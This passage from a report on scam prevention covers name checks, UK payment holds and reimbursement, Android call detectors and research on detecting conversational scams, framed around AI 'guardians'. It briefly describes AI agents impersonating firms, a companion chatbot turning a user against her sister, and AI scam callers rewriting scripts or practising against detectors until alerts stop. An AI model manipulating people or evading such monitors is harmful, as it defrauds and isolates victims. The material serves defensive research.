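Unlike the British bodies, the French bank Natixis has published a full breakdown of the answers. *Verification of Payee*, by Cazenave and Hollette, reports that in December and January the answer was "match" for 66% of payments, "almost match" for 13% and "no match" for 19%, while 2% got no answer. They say these figures agree with what they see at their own bank.

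Far fewer than a fifth of French transfers are fraudulent, so nearly all of those mismatches must have innocent causes. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists typing errors, special characters, shared accounts and payees who don't go by their official name as causes. Some French payers copied the name from an official bank document and still didn't get an exact match, because the document didn't show the company's legal name.

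The match rate also depends on how well banks keep their records and compare names. nocash.ro's *Verification of Payee* (2026) quotes a SurePay manager who puts the rate at about 44% in basic installations and above 80% in the most mature markets. He has a product to sell, but the difference is large, and he attributes it to data quality and matching rules. Looser rules would cut false alarms, but they would also let a criminal pass the check with a name that is only roughly right.

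It is harder to find out how many people stop. Cazenave and Hollette say that the check had little effect on the number of transfers, although banks had feared that anxious customers would abandon payments. If one in five of the payers who saw "no match" had given up for good, transfers would have dropped by nearly 4%. Most of these payers seem to have corrected the name or paid anyway.

Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that 68% of people surveyed in Latvia in February 2026 had noticed the new check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped to prevent an incorrect transfer. But people can't always tell whether a transfer would have gone wrong, and an incorrect transfer may just be a typing error.

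Australia has better data on people who stop a payment after a name check. Its scheme began in July 2025 and checks first-time payments to an account number. Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026) reports more than 150 million checks in the first year. At one financial institution, customers abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match". Over 10,000 of those payments were going to accounts on a list kept by the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, through which banks share information about crime.

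That is about 2% of the abandoned payments. The true share of scams may be higher, because a list of known accounts will leave out new ones. Many of the other payers probably fixed a typing error and then sent the money. Australian Payments Plus doesn't say how many "no match" answers the institution's customers received, so we can't calculate how often customers stopped after seeing one. But it reports that customers spend about three times as long on a "no match" screen as on a "match" screen, so at least some of them are reading it.

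### Checking facts instead of judging words

A name check is useful to a guardian because it doesn't require deciding whether anyone is being manipulative. It compares the claimed name with the bank's record for the account, which the manipulator doesn't control. An AI system more persuasive than any human criminal still can't change that record, but it might come up with a better excuse for the mismatch.

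A guardian that checks an account name also doesn't have to listen to Ellen's calls, and it can give her a specific warning. She can verify a warning like "This account belongs to J. Marsh, not to your bank." If the guardian told her only that the caller's language seems manipulative, she would have to trust its judgement over her own.

A guardian could check other facts in the same way. Banks are starting to use lists of registered investment firms and government agencies, and UK Finance says these lists are helping to reduce impersonation and investment scams. The age of an account might also be useful. Miss B's money went to an account that was about a month old. But the ombudsman in her case noted that new business accounts often receive a lot of money in their first weeks, so a guardian that relied on age alone would often raise false alarms.

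### When the other party is an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent contacts Ellen and claims to represent her energy supplier. The closest equivalent of a name check would be for her guardian to look the agent up in a register of agents and the organisations that run them, then compare the entry with the agent's claim. The guardian would not rely on anything the agent said about itself. Using names alone would cause the same trouble as in France. Cazenave and Hollette want companies to use identifiers such as VAT numbers, which are less open to interpretation, and a register of agents would need something similar.

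A register would expose an impostor, but a dishonest operator could register too. HSBC, for example, had seen a valid government identity document before it opened the account that received Miss B's money. A missing entry would also be a useful warning only if nearly every honest agent were registered. If only half were, Ellen's guardian could infer very little from a missing entry, and impostors could stay off the register, just as Dutch fraudsters moved to foreign accounts.

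The guardian would also try to identify the agent's principal, the person or firm whose interests the agent serves. This can differ from the operator. A travel site might run a booking agent and take money from a hotel chain to favour the chain's rooms. The register would correctly name the travel site, but Ellen would still not know about the hotel chain. Banks have to establish who holds an account, but there is no comparable record of who pays to influence an agent. Unless someone audited such arrangements, the guardian would have to rely on the operator's declaration.

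Calling back is simpler and needs no register. The Payment Systems Regulator tells people who get a call like Ellen's to hang up and contact the organisation on its public number, or to dial 159, a British short number that connects callers to their bank. *Verification of Payee*, an advice page from the Irish bank EBS, warns customers not to use phone numbers from an email or text, because criminals can fake these. Miss B's caller sent her a text that appeared in the same thread as genuine messages from her bank.

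A guardian could store trusted numbers and make the call itself, which would help someone who is too frightened to hang up. If Ellen's bank could confirm within seconds whether it had rung her, the guardian wouldn't need to analyse the conversation. The guardian would need her permission, and the bank would need a way to answer without revealing her affairs to anyone who asked.

However, a call back only establishes that the other party is who it claims to be. A romance fraudster will answer the number his victim has been calling for months. A shop can truthfully confirm that the agent pushing an overpriced warranty is its own. If a companion chatbot is slowly turning its user against her sister, its maker can still confirm that the chatbot is genuine. No register lists whether the sister deserves it, so a guardian would have to read the conversation to judge.

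## Payment warnings, delays and who bears the loss

If a payee gives their real name, a name check finds nothing wrong, and the bank has to get the customer to stop and think. British banks can do this with warnings, questions, phone calls and delays. Since October 2024, they have had to repay eligible customers when these measures fail to protect them.

### From a general warning to a hold

The mildest kind of friction is a general warning, which every customer sees whatever they are paying for. For a more specific warning, the app asks what the money is for, then describes scams that are common in payments of that kind. Ellen would say she was paying for a kitchen, as her caller told her to, and would probably get a warning about dishonest builders instead of the scam she was facing.

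An app can also ask questions, such as whether anyone has told the customer to move money to keep it safe. If the answers are worrying, staff can phone the customer. Banks told the consultancy Frontier Economics that, in high-risk cases, specialist teams often had to speak to customers directly to interrupt a scam, which they called "breaking the spell". The bank can also hold the payment while staff make enquiries.

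The PSR's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* explains why friction might work. Fraudsters keep their victims thinking quickly and emotionally, so they don't examine what they are told. A bank can slow the decision down, or get the customer to spend more of the time they already take on checking. But most payments are legitimate and routine, and customers who see a warning every time may learn to dismiss it. Some people have also made up their minds by the time they reach the payment screen and just want to finish. The report therefore suggests considering earlier warnings, in the marketplace or messaging app where the scam begins. A bank usually has no access to those apps, but a guardian on the user's phone might.

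Research on victims also suggests that time matters. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that urgency was the cue most strongly associated with paying. Which?, a British consumer organisation, identified two main tactics in its research with victims: creating urgency and coaching victims past their bank's warnings. Holding a payment makes it harder to rush the victim, but also gives the fraudster more time to coach them.

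*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* also points out that people may disregard a message from a bank or public authority if the fraudster claims to be from one. Ellen thinks her bank is on the phone, so the caller can explain away whatever her bank's app displays.

### The 2024 law on delays

British banks used to have to process or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) has let them hold a payment past that deadline, but only if by then they have reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer led to it. The bank can hold the payment while it contacts the payer or another relevant person, but only for as long as those enquiries require and no later than the end of the fourth business day after it received the order.

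The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes this as an extra 72 hours, but only business days count. If Ellen ordered her payment on a Friday, the bank could hold it until the end of the following Thursday.

The bank must tell Ellen about the hold, the reasons for it and what it needs from her by the end of the next business day, unless telling her would be unlawful. It must also cover any charges or interest she has to pay because of the delay, whether or not the payment eventually goes through. This gives the bank a small financial reason to avoid false alarms. But if she were buying a house and the seller pulled out because of the delay, these regulations would not make the bank compensate her for losing the purchase.

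The law allows banks to hold payments but doesn't require them to, as *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), a consultation by Britain's financial conduct regulator, the FCA, explains. This new power applies only to sterling payments within the UK. The FCA's final guidance, *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), also covers delays to incoming payments that a firm suspects are fraudulent.

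It's hard to tell how well the power works. The Treasury does not collect data on it, the minister said in HM Treasury's *Payments* (2026), answering a June 2026 parliamentary question about how often banks had used the power in 2025 and how much fraud they had interrupted. As with the Banking Protocol, nobody can work out the precision of these interventions from public figures.

In a survey reported by Finextra, 75% of UK adults doubted that delaying some payments for up to 72 hours is an effective way to prevent fraud, and only a third said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. The 75% figure only measures opinion, and people who aren't being defrauded may be poor judges of what would stop them from paying if they were. Banks still have good reason to try delays, because they recover little of the money once it has been sent. Frontier Economics found that banks recovered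 only 16% of the value of the claims they had to reimburse.

### Trials of warnings

There is little good evidence on how well payment warnings work. In the most informative experiment, *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) randomly assigned British adults to different versions of a mock banking app. Of these, 8,958 completed all three payment tasks, which were an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One request was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud.

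Participants had a small amount of real money at stake, with every £1,000 in the experiment worth £1. According to Open Banking (2021), which commissioned the experiment, they earned half the value of each honest payment they made and lost the full value of any fraudulent payment they made or honest payment they cancelled.

| Version of the app | Participants who paid the fraudster | Honest payments completed |
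| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary app | 22% | 57% |
| Prominent buttons to cancel or postpone | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings aimed at risky payments | no significant change | 65% |
| Both of these changes | 4% | 50% |

The buttons, which gave people easy ways to back out, including an option to call the bank, made the biggest difference. Aiming the warnings at risky payments didn't significantly reduce fraud on its own, but people completed more honest payments, perhaps because they saw fewer pointless warnings. The combination cut fraudulent payments by about four fifths and honest ones by seven percentage points.

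Another version added text stressing how much the customer could lose. This reduced fraudulent payments by only 18%, and the effect was no longer significant when the fraud came third, after two honest payments. The effect of the buttons didn't fade in the same way, and the combined version cut fraudulent payments from 18% to 1% when the fraud came third.

The tax scam is the closest to Ellen's call because it relies on fear of an authority. The text about losses had no effect here, possibly because participants worried more about the legal consequences of not paying. The combined version still reduced payments to the fake tax office from 17% to 3%.

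The researchers also made the app misjudge some honest payments as risky. Participants then completed about three percentage points fewer honest payments than with an accurate app, and fraud didn't change significantly. False alarms therefore did fairly little harm in this experiment, but three payments may be too few for people to learn to ignore the warnings.

These results probably don't apply directly to real payments. Participants knew from the instructions that some payments might not be legitimate, whereas Ellen would get no such notice. Even with the ordinary app, they refused 43% of honest payments, although refusing cost them money. Akesson and colleagues think this suspicion may have exaggerated the harm to honest payments. It may have exaggerated the benefits too, since a cancel button is most useful to someone who already has doubts. There was also no caller telling participants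 to ignore the buttons.

A trial in a live banking app would be better evidence, but Akesson and colleagues estimate that it might need many millions of payments, because fraud is so rare, and it would miss frauds that victims don't report. Even so, *How to Combat Cyber Scams?* (2023) is a registered plan for a randomised trial on a major Chinese payment platform, due to run for five days in August 2023. The registry still lists it as "in development", the same status as *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, a trial in a simulated app by researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin.

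Teaching people to spot scams for themselves has had mixed results. *Financial fraud in developing countries* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in Kenya in which the usual tips didn't help people tell scam messages from genuine ones. The tips made them too cautious, partly because genuine official messages often have the features the tips warn about. A guardian that relied on the same features would also raise false alarms.

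Warning letters in Australia seem to have worked much better. Risky transfers fell by 75% after the country's consumer regulator sent letters to potential fraud victims, according to The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers*. The wording of the letters varied, but the study didn't show clearly which version worked best. Some recipients might have stopped sending money anyway, so the letters may not explain the whole drop. One advantage of a letter is that people can read it when the fraudster isn't on the phone.

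### Splitting the loss between two firms

Before October 2024, victims of APP scams in Britain depended largely on a voluntary code for refunds. In 2023, firms that had signed it repaid 68% of the money their customers lost, compared with 17% at other firms. The firm that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, whether it had signed or not.

The reimbursement requirement changed this. If Ellen sent her £8,000 and made an eligible claim, her bank would normally have to repay her within five business days, minus an excess of up to £100. The firm holding the "safe account" would bear half the cost. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim and lets firms refuse customers who were too careless, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. It doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, or transfers between accounts that the customer controls.

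Frontier Economics evaluated the rule for the PSR and published its findings in July 2026. It collected monthly data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, along with 15 survey responses and 25 interviews. It dated each scam by the month the victim paid. Victims had had less time to report the most recent scams, so it estimated the change in value using only scams reported within six months of the payment.

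The evaluation compared the period from April to December 2023, before the regulator had finalised the rule, with the period from October 2024 to September 2025. It treated the months between as a transition, because firms may already have been preparing, and adjusted for the rise in scam losses every summer.

After the rule came in, the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower, or £73 million a year. Scam losses also dropped from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so lower payment activity doesn't explain the fall. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, and rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of low-value scams. Part of this rise may come from fraudsters asking for several small payments instead of one large one.

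The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR's much higher figure of 97% covers only claims within the scope of the rule. Frontier Economics estimates that the total amount repaid didn't change, because firms were repaying a larger share of a smaller loss. Firms also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on detecting and preventing fraud, but also on handling claims and reporting. Subtracting these costs from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

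The evaluation found no evidence for some people's prediction that customers would become reckless if they expected a refund. But it was a weak test, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the policy existed.

### Late reports and fraud that moved elsewhere

The PSR says there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams per year "due to the policy". Frontier Economics concludes more cautiously that the rule was at least partly responsible for the fall in losses. Every firm came under the rule at the same time, so Frontier had no control group and couldn't make a comparison like the one Carlin and colleagues made between US states.

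Frontier Economics also had only one year of data, which is too short to capture scams that victims report late. It cites evidence from a firm representing victims that people take as long as 18 months, on average, to report an investment scam, so most investment scams from the first year of the rule could be missing from the data.

Banks have used this to dispute the result. UK Finance said that its own figures show APP losses rising 19% in 2025, and that the evaluation under-reports romance and investment scams. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 total includes scams from before the rule. It also includes business and international payments that the rule doesn't cover. When Frontier Economics rearranged its data by claim date and left out investment scams, its levels and trends were broadly similar to UK Finance's.

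Both sets of figures can therefore be right. The 21% fall is good evidence about scams that victims report quickly but weak evidence about slow ones, which are the better comparison for a manipulative chatbot.

Some fraud may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international APP scams were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million in 2025. Most people interviewed for the evaluation believed that fraudsters were switching payment methods. APP scams involving crypto exchanges also grew, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they had been rising since mid-2023, and the increase probably partly reflects the growth of crypto. Many of these scams are already included in the main data, so money moving to crypto doesn't fully explain the 21% fall.

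Frontier Economics also calculated the net benefit as if the rule had caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams. In the same calculation, it added £18 million for late-reported scams, assuming that they had fallen as much as the others. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier still concludes that the benefit is probably positive, arguing that fraud would have grown without the rule as online payments increased and criminals made more use of AI. Such growth is plausible, but the evaluation couldn't measure it.

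### What honest customers put up with

Stronger controls meant more checks for some honest customers. The extra friction came mainly from payment monitoring and interventions, and mostly affected payments and customers that firms considered risky. These included crypto and international payments, accounts suspected of handling stolen money, and potentially vulnerable customers. Some banks said they no longer relied on simple limits on payment size and now chose interventions based on the type of scam, the payment's value and the customer's risk.

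Frontier Economics found little evidence of wider harm. Use of Faster Payments kept growing. One provider of open banking, which lets customers pay from their bank account through another company's app, suggested that extra approval screens might be causing people to abandon payments. But its overall completion rates were roughly stable, and it had only one year of data.

Total payments are a crude measure of harm to honest customers. If someone has to wait three days to pay a builder, the payment still counts towards the total. The evaluation didn't estimate the cost of these delays. Before the rule came in, the PSR estimated that friction and delayed payments would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. If that estimate is about right, these costs could cancel out much of the £17 million to £29 million net benefit.

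### Firms that have to pay for a miss

The firms with the worst records improved the most. Among firms receiving scam payments, the five with the highest fraud rates before the rule cut those rates by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't improve at all. Among sending firms, the five worst cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

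One would expect this if the rule worked, because firms with a lot of fraud had the most to lose. But it could also have happened because firms with poor controls can improve cheaply by copying better ones, or because a firm often does better after an unusually bad year. Confirmation of Payee was also expanding in October 2023 and October 2024. Frontier Economics thinks most of its effect came earlier, because the largest banking groups, which handle about 90% of transactions, already had it. That argument is weaker for smaller firms, which may have had both high fraud rates and late name checks.

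The interviews make the financial explanation more convincing. One firm that hadn't signed the voluntary code said the new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. The firm then introduced machine-learning models, a way to hold and release risky payments, and clearer name-check messages. It reported losses about 50% below its forecast. Firms that had already been repaying victims said they made smaller changes, mostly by speeding up existing plans.

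The rule gave receiving firms the clearest new incentive. Criminals often send stolen money to a "mule" account, which someone uses to receive or pass on the funds. Before the rule, a firm that failed to spot such an account usually didn't have to repay the victim. Once receiving firms were liable for half of the loss, many introduced new monitoring of incoming payments. One firm that had signed the code said that, without the rule, it would not have made major changes to its mule controls during another large project.

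Publicity seems to have had much less effect. Since October 2023, the PSR has published data on fraud and refunds at individual firms. Most interviewees discussed the data only when prompted, and firms mainly used it to compare themselves with competitors. The evaluation found no evidence that publishing the data directly changed how firms prevented fraud.

Unauthorised fraud is a rough comparison. British firms already had to reimburse its victims, and UK Finance says they stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal this way in 2025. This kind of fraud is also easier to stop, because the customer wants the bank to block the payment.

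The main lesson for AI guardians is that firms put more effort into detection when they have to pay for the fraud they miss. A guardian's maker might do the same if it were liable for some of its users' losses. But a maker liable only for misses could make the guardian interrupt too often, because the user would bear most of the harm from a false alarm. British law on payment delays corrects for this only slightly, by making banks cover any resulting charges and interest.

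The rule for receiving firms suggests that companies can also be held liable when manipulators use their services. Britain's reimbursement requirement makes only payment firms pay, even though fraud that starts on online platforms makes up 69% of cases and 30% of losses, and calls and texts account for another 12% of cases and 31% of losses. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. If platforms respond as the banks did, publishing the data will not change much on its own.

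## Scam detectors on phones

Software on Ellen's phone could monitor the call, which her bank can't do. Google, which makes the Android operating system, has built several protections that work during a call, and some of them are close to being guardians.

### A detector that listens to the call

Google (2024) first released Scam Detection for calls on its Pixel phones. An AI model on the phone analyses the conversation as it happens and warns the user if it sounds like a scam. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery.

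If the model detects a very likely scam, the phone shows a notification, makes a sound and vibrates, according to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*. The user can tap "End call", or dismiss the alert by tapping "Not a scam". Newer Pixels use Gemini Nano, a small language model, and older ones use other machine-learning models. Google says the phone does all the processing itself and doesn't store the audio or a transcript, or send them anywhere.

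The feature is off by default, so Ellen would have to turn it on before the fraudster rang. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* explains that it never runs on calls with her contacts. This prevents a false alarm when her son asks to borrow money, but it also means the feature would not check calls from a romance fraudster whose number she saved months ago.

The phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes to let the other person know that the detector is on. A scammer who recognises the beep could tell Ellen to ignore the alert, or to switch the detector off for that call, which takes a few taps. *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Android will block a different change, enabling developer options, during calls with unknown contacts, so that scammers can't talk people into changing security settings.

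Google's help page lists twelve countries where Pixel owners can use the call detector, and Google has also brought it to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. In September 2026, Gangwar found signs in Google's phone app that Xiaomi phones might be next (*Google's Scam Detection feature is expanding to even more Android brands*).

A similar detector in Google Messages works in more than 20 countries. On some recent phones, it uses Gemini to look for the gradual patterns of job and romance scams. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an optional mode, which Google announced in October 2026, that uses larger Gemini models in the cloud to judge conversations with unknown senders. Google says the system encrypts the data so that not even Google can read it. A larger model may recognise slow scams better, but the messages have to leave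 the phone.

### Protections that ignore the words

Android also has protections that don't depend on what the caller says, including one for people who open a banking app while sharing their screen with a stranger. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (2025) announced a British pilot of this protection with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. Google has since extended the pilot to most major UK banks and started others in the United States, Brazil and India, according to *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*.

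The warning appears if the user opens a participating app while sharing their screen on a call with a number they haven't saved. It fills most of the screen and tells the user not to follow the caller's instructions, 9to5Google reports. A large red button ends the call and the screen sharing. Anyone who wants to continue must wait 30 seconds, which Google hopes will break the scammer's "spell".

This trigger is narrow, so it probably causes few false alarms, though it could interrupt a nephew who is helping his aunt from a new number. It also misses many scams. Ellen's caller never asked to see her screen, so she would have received no warning. Even if he had asked, he could have kept talking to her for the whole 30 seconds.

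Another protection, verified financial calls, serves the same purpose as calling the bank back to verify a call. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced it in partnership with the banks Revolut, Itaú and Nubank. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling. If it isn't, the phone hangs up and notifies the user. The phone also hangs up on calls from numbers that the bank uses only to receive calls.

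Google's announcement says that the phone ends the call if the app confirms that the bank isn't calling. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* says that the phone ends it if the bank can't confirm that the call is genuine. Under the second rule, the phone might hang up on real bank staff if the bank's system failed.

The user must also have installed the bank's app and signed in. The feature targets callers who fake the bank's number, so a scammer who calls from an ordinary number and claims to be from the bank would probably get through.

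Google has a similar check for personal contacts. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) explains that when a contact calls, the contact's phone sends a silent signal to confirm the call. If the signal is missing, the user's phone checks with the contact's phone whether it is making a call. If it isn't, the user gets a warning to hang up. The check doesn't analyse the caller's voice, so even a perfect AI copy of a contact's voice wouldn't get past it. Both people must use Google's phone app.

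| Protection | What sets it off | What the phone does | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam Detection for calls | The conversation sounds like a scam | Alerts the user | Off |
| In-call protection for financial apps | A participating app, screen sharing and an unsaved number | Warns the user and imposes a 30-second wait | On for participating apps |
| Verified financial calls | The bank's app doesn't confirm the call | Ends the call | On for participating apps |
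| Fake call detection | The contact's phone isn't making the call | Warns the user to hang up | On |

Only one of these four detectors listens to the conversation, and it is also the only one that users have to turn on. The detector that hangs up without asking the user relies on a fact that the bank can check.

### Following a conversation turn by turn

Google describes how its call detector works only in outline. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, describe a detector for text chats in much more detail. A phone version would first have to transcribe the call, but it could then follow the same steps:

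1. A language model checks each message from the other person for links, phone numbers and email addresses. If the message names a company, the system checks whether these details belong to it.
2. After three messages, a model called the investigator summarises the conversation. It notes who the sender claims to be, who they appear to be, and how serious the threat is.
3. Another model reads the summary, the latest messages and the results of the checks, and decides whether the conversation is heading towards a scam.
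4. If it is, the system writes the user a short warning in plain language.

The investigator updates its summary every five messages if it detects no threat, and every two if the threat is high. When Ellen's caller mentioned the kitchen, a detector that read only that sentence might have found nothing suspicious, but the summary might already have recorded that he claimed to be from her bank, had accused the branch staff and wanted her to move her savings.

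To measure how much the summary helps, the researchers compared their system with one that read only the last six messages, using 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters. Half of the conversations had at least 469 messages. The six-message version caught 48% of them, while the full system caught them all. Rereading the whole conversation at regular intervals would also preserve the early evidence, but the researchers estimate that it would require processing over 22 times as much text on average, which matters on a phone with a small model and a battery.

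A detector can also compare the call with the usual order of a scam. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 571 recorded Korean calls in which criminals posed as prosecutors. Two crime profilers labelled the purpose of the scammers' lines, and the researchers counted which purposes tended to follow each other. They found 251 pairs that came up together significantly more often than by chance. For example, a scammer who asks whether the victim knows a certain suspect often goes on to give the suspect's age and home town.

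The researchers trained small language models to predict the scammer's next line. Such a prediction could make a warning more convincing, because the user can check whether it comes true. If Ellen's phone warned her that the caller was about to ask her to keep the payment secret, and he then did, she would have a reason to trust the phone besides its maker's claims.

Every detector also needs a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before it alerts the user. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more scams but also interrupts honest conversations more often.

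### Accuracy on recorded conversations

Adnan and colleagues tested their system on 278 conversations it hadn't seen, 128 of them scams and 150 honest. It caught 126 of the scams and raised false alarms on four of the honest conversations, for an overall accuracy of 97.8%. On average, it detected a scam at about the fifth message.

Most of the honest conversations came from general collections of dialogue and looked nothing like scams. The researchers therefore wrote 76 harder ones, such as a genuine fraud alert from a bank and a request from a relative who really needs money. The system wrongly flagged five of these, or 6.6%. Two of those were among the ten that began with a wrong number. It flagged none of the ten genuine bank alerts, which is encouraging for someone like Ellen, whose real bank may also call about fraud.

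The system caught all 83 romance frauds, but that collection contains no honest conversations, so a detector that flagged everyone would have had the same perfect score. Half of the detections came by the sixth message, long before most of these fraudsters asked for money, so it's hard to know whether the system had recognised fraud or just a friendly stranger. The 76 harder conversations don't settle this, because none of them was an honest romance.

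The system also used a model with 671 billion parameters, which is far too large for a phone. Kim and colleagues tested smaller models that might fit. After training on the prosecutor scams, one with 2.4 billion parameters classified 94% of conversation excerpts correctly. Its errors imply false alarms on about one honest excerpt in eight. A model with 10.8 billion parameters reduced that to about one in fifty, but the researchers intended models of that size for police servers.

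Three commercial models without this training, including GPT-4o, flagged about half of the honest excerpts, all of which involved real police officers summoning someone for questioning. Those models are long out of date, so current ones may do much better. The trained models were tested on the same kinds of calls they had learned from, and might do worse on a different scam.

### People with and without a detector

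Adnan and colleagues also ran two user studies. In one, 100 people judged 12 conversations without help. They recognised 73.5% of the scams, but judged only 49.5% of the honest conversations safe. They were unsure in about a fifth of their answers. Unaided people therefore seem to raise many false alarms too.

In the other study, 45 different people used the detector and saw a total of 270 scam warnings. They chose a safe action after 86.7% of all the warnings, but after only two thirds of the 33 warnings they disagreed with. They continued the conversation after seven of those 33.

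There was no comparison group using the same conversations without warnings, so we can't tell how much, if any, of the 86.7% was due to the warnings. In the unaided study, 83% of people chose the safer response when asked about a conversation with pressure, secrecy or an urgent payment. The two studies asked different questions, so comparing these figures doesn't measure the effect of a warning, but that effect could have been small.

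Participants' trust in AI safety advice rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5 after they used the detector. The researchers are suspicious of this result because no one's rating fell. They think participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### Alerts during a simulated call

Kim and colleagues' experiment is closer to Ellen's situation because people listened to a scam call as it unfolded. Ninety Korean adults heard actors perform a call from a fake prosecutor in five stages. The researchers told them beforehand that the caller might be genuine or a scammer.

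One group of 30 got no alerts. Another got a single alert at stage 4, when the caller asked for bank details. The last group got predictions of the caller's next line throughout the call, along with a scam warning, an alert tone and the Korean police logo. After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 (an investigator) to 7 (a scammer), where 4 meant "not sure".

| Stage of the call | No alerts | One alert, at stage 4 | Repeated alerts |
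| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. Links the listener to the crime | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. Sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. Asks for bank details | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. Threatens a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The differences between the groups were statistically significant only at stages 4 and 5. Kim and colleagues conclude that repeated, specific alerts work better than a single warning, which had no significant effect when they averaged suspicion over the whole call. But that average includes three stages before the single alert appeared. At stage 5, people who had seen one alert were almost as suspicious as people who had seen alerts throughout. A t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.02 for the difference between one alert and none at that stage, without correcting for multiple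 comparisons. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a well-timed alert works than that repeating alerts adds much.

If repeated alerts do help, the predictions may not be the reason, because the repeated alerts also had a sound and a police logo, while the single alert was only visual. The researchers also chose accurate predictions to show, whereas a real detector would sometimes be wrong.

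The ratings at stage 3 are the most worrying, because people in the repeated-alert group had already seen warnings that the call was a scam and their average rating was still only a little above "not sure". All three groups grew less suspicious as the caller calmly explained the procedure. The participants had nothing to lose and knew the call might be fake, so someone who believes a prosecutor is investigating her might be harder to warn.

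Suspicion also doesn't guarantee that someone will hang up. Kim and colleagues list the intention to end the call among the outcomes they wanted to study, but their published questionnaire has no question about it and they report no figures for it. So the experiment doesn't show whether alerts made anyone more willing to hang up.

### What Google's figures count

Google says Android protects people from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That number includes everything Android blocks or flags as possible spam, so it is a poor measure of how many people a warning saved from a scam. Google also describes one user, an IT professional, who stayed on a convincing call from a fake bank until Scam Detection warned him. He hung up and checked his banking app.

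Google says only that the British pilot of the screen-sharing warning helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. It doesn't say how many people saw the warning, how many waited 30 seconds and continued, or how many of the calls were legitimate. A survey that Google commissioned found that Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report a week without scam texts. But this result concerns texts that didn't arrive, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

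Google also commissioned Leviathan Security Group's *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025), which compared the protections on four phones over a month. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, December 2026) cited a newer Leviathan evaluation as evidence that Android offers the best built-in scam protection. Comparing features can show which phone has more of them, but not how much money they save or how many legitimate calls they interrupt.

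Independent field figures on those two questions are still missing. They are harder to collect because Scam Detection, to protect privacy, keeps no recording that anyone could check after an alert. Researchers would need volunteers who agreed to record their calls. The screen-sharing warning would be easier to study because it reached different banks at different times, so researchers could make the same kind of comparison as Carlin and colleagues.

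### Callers with AI voices

There are also no tests on calls made by AI voices. Kim and colleagues used actors, with scripts taken from calls recorded between 2015 and 2019. Adnan and colleagues' system caught all 18 of the ChatGPT-written scams in their test, but these were text chats with a fixed script.

A detector that reads a transcript should work as well on a synthetic voice as on a human one. It is harder to handle an AI caller that changes what it says. Kim and colleagues' method works because organised call centres reuse their scripts, but an AI system could write a new script for each victim. Its operator could also buy a phone with the detector on it and have the AI system practise until the alerts stopped. Replaying old calls would not test for this kind of adaptation, so researchers would have to let the caller adapt during the test.

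## An AI adviser that warns the user privately

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak and colleagues tested a guardian against an AI manipulator that, unlike the scripted callers in the phone tests, responded to what a real person typed. The guardian cut the manipulator's success by more than half, even though the guardian ran on a weaker model.

### What the warden looks for

The warden is an ordinary language model with about a page of instructions and no special training. After each message from the AI adviser, it reads the visible conversation so far and either sends the user a private note or stays silent. Then the user replies. The warden can't block anything.

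The warden's instructions allow a note only when it sees evidence of a problem, such as false urgency, appeals to guilt, someone impersonating an authority, pressure that grows after the user resists, or attempts to get round normal procedures. It should stay silent if a request looks routine, the user is coping, or its concern is speculative. Each note rates the risk as medium or high and gives a warning of two or three sentences, including one concrete thing to do.

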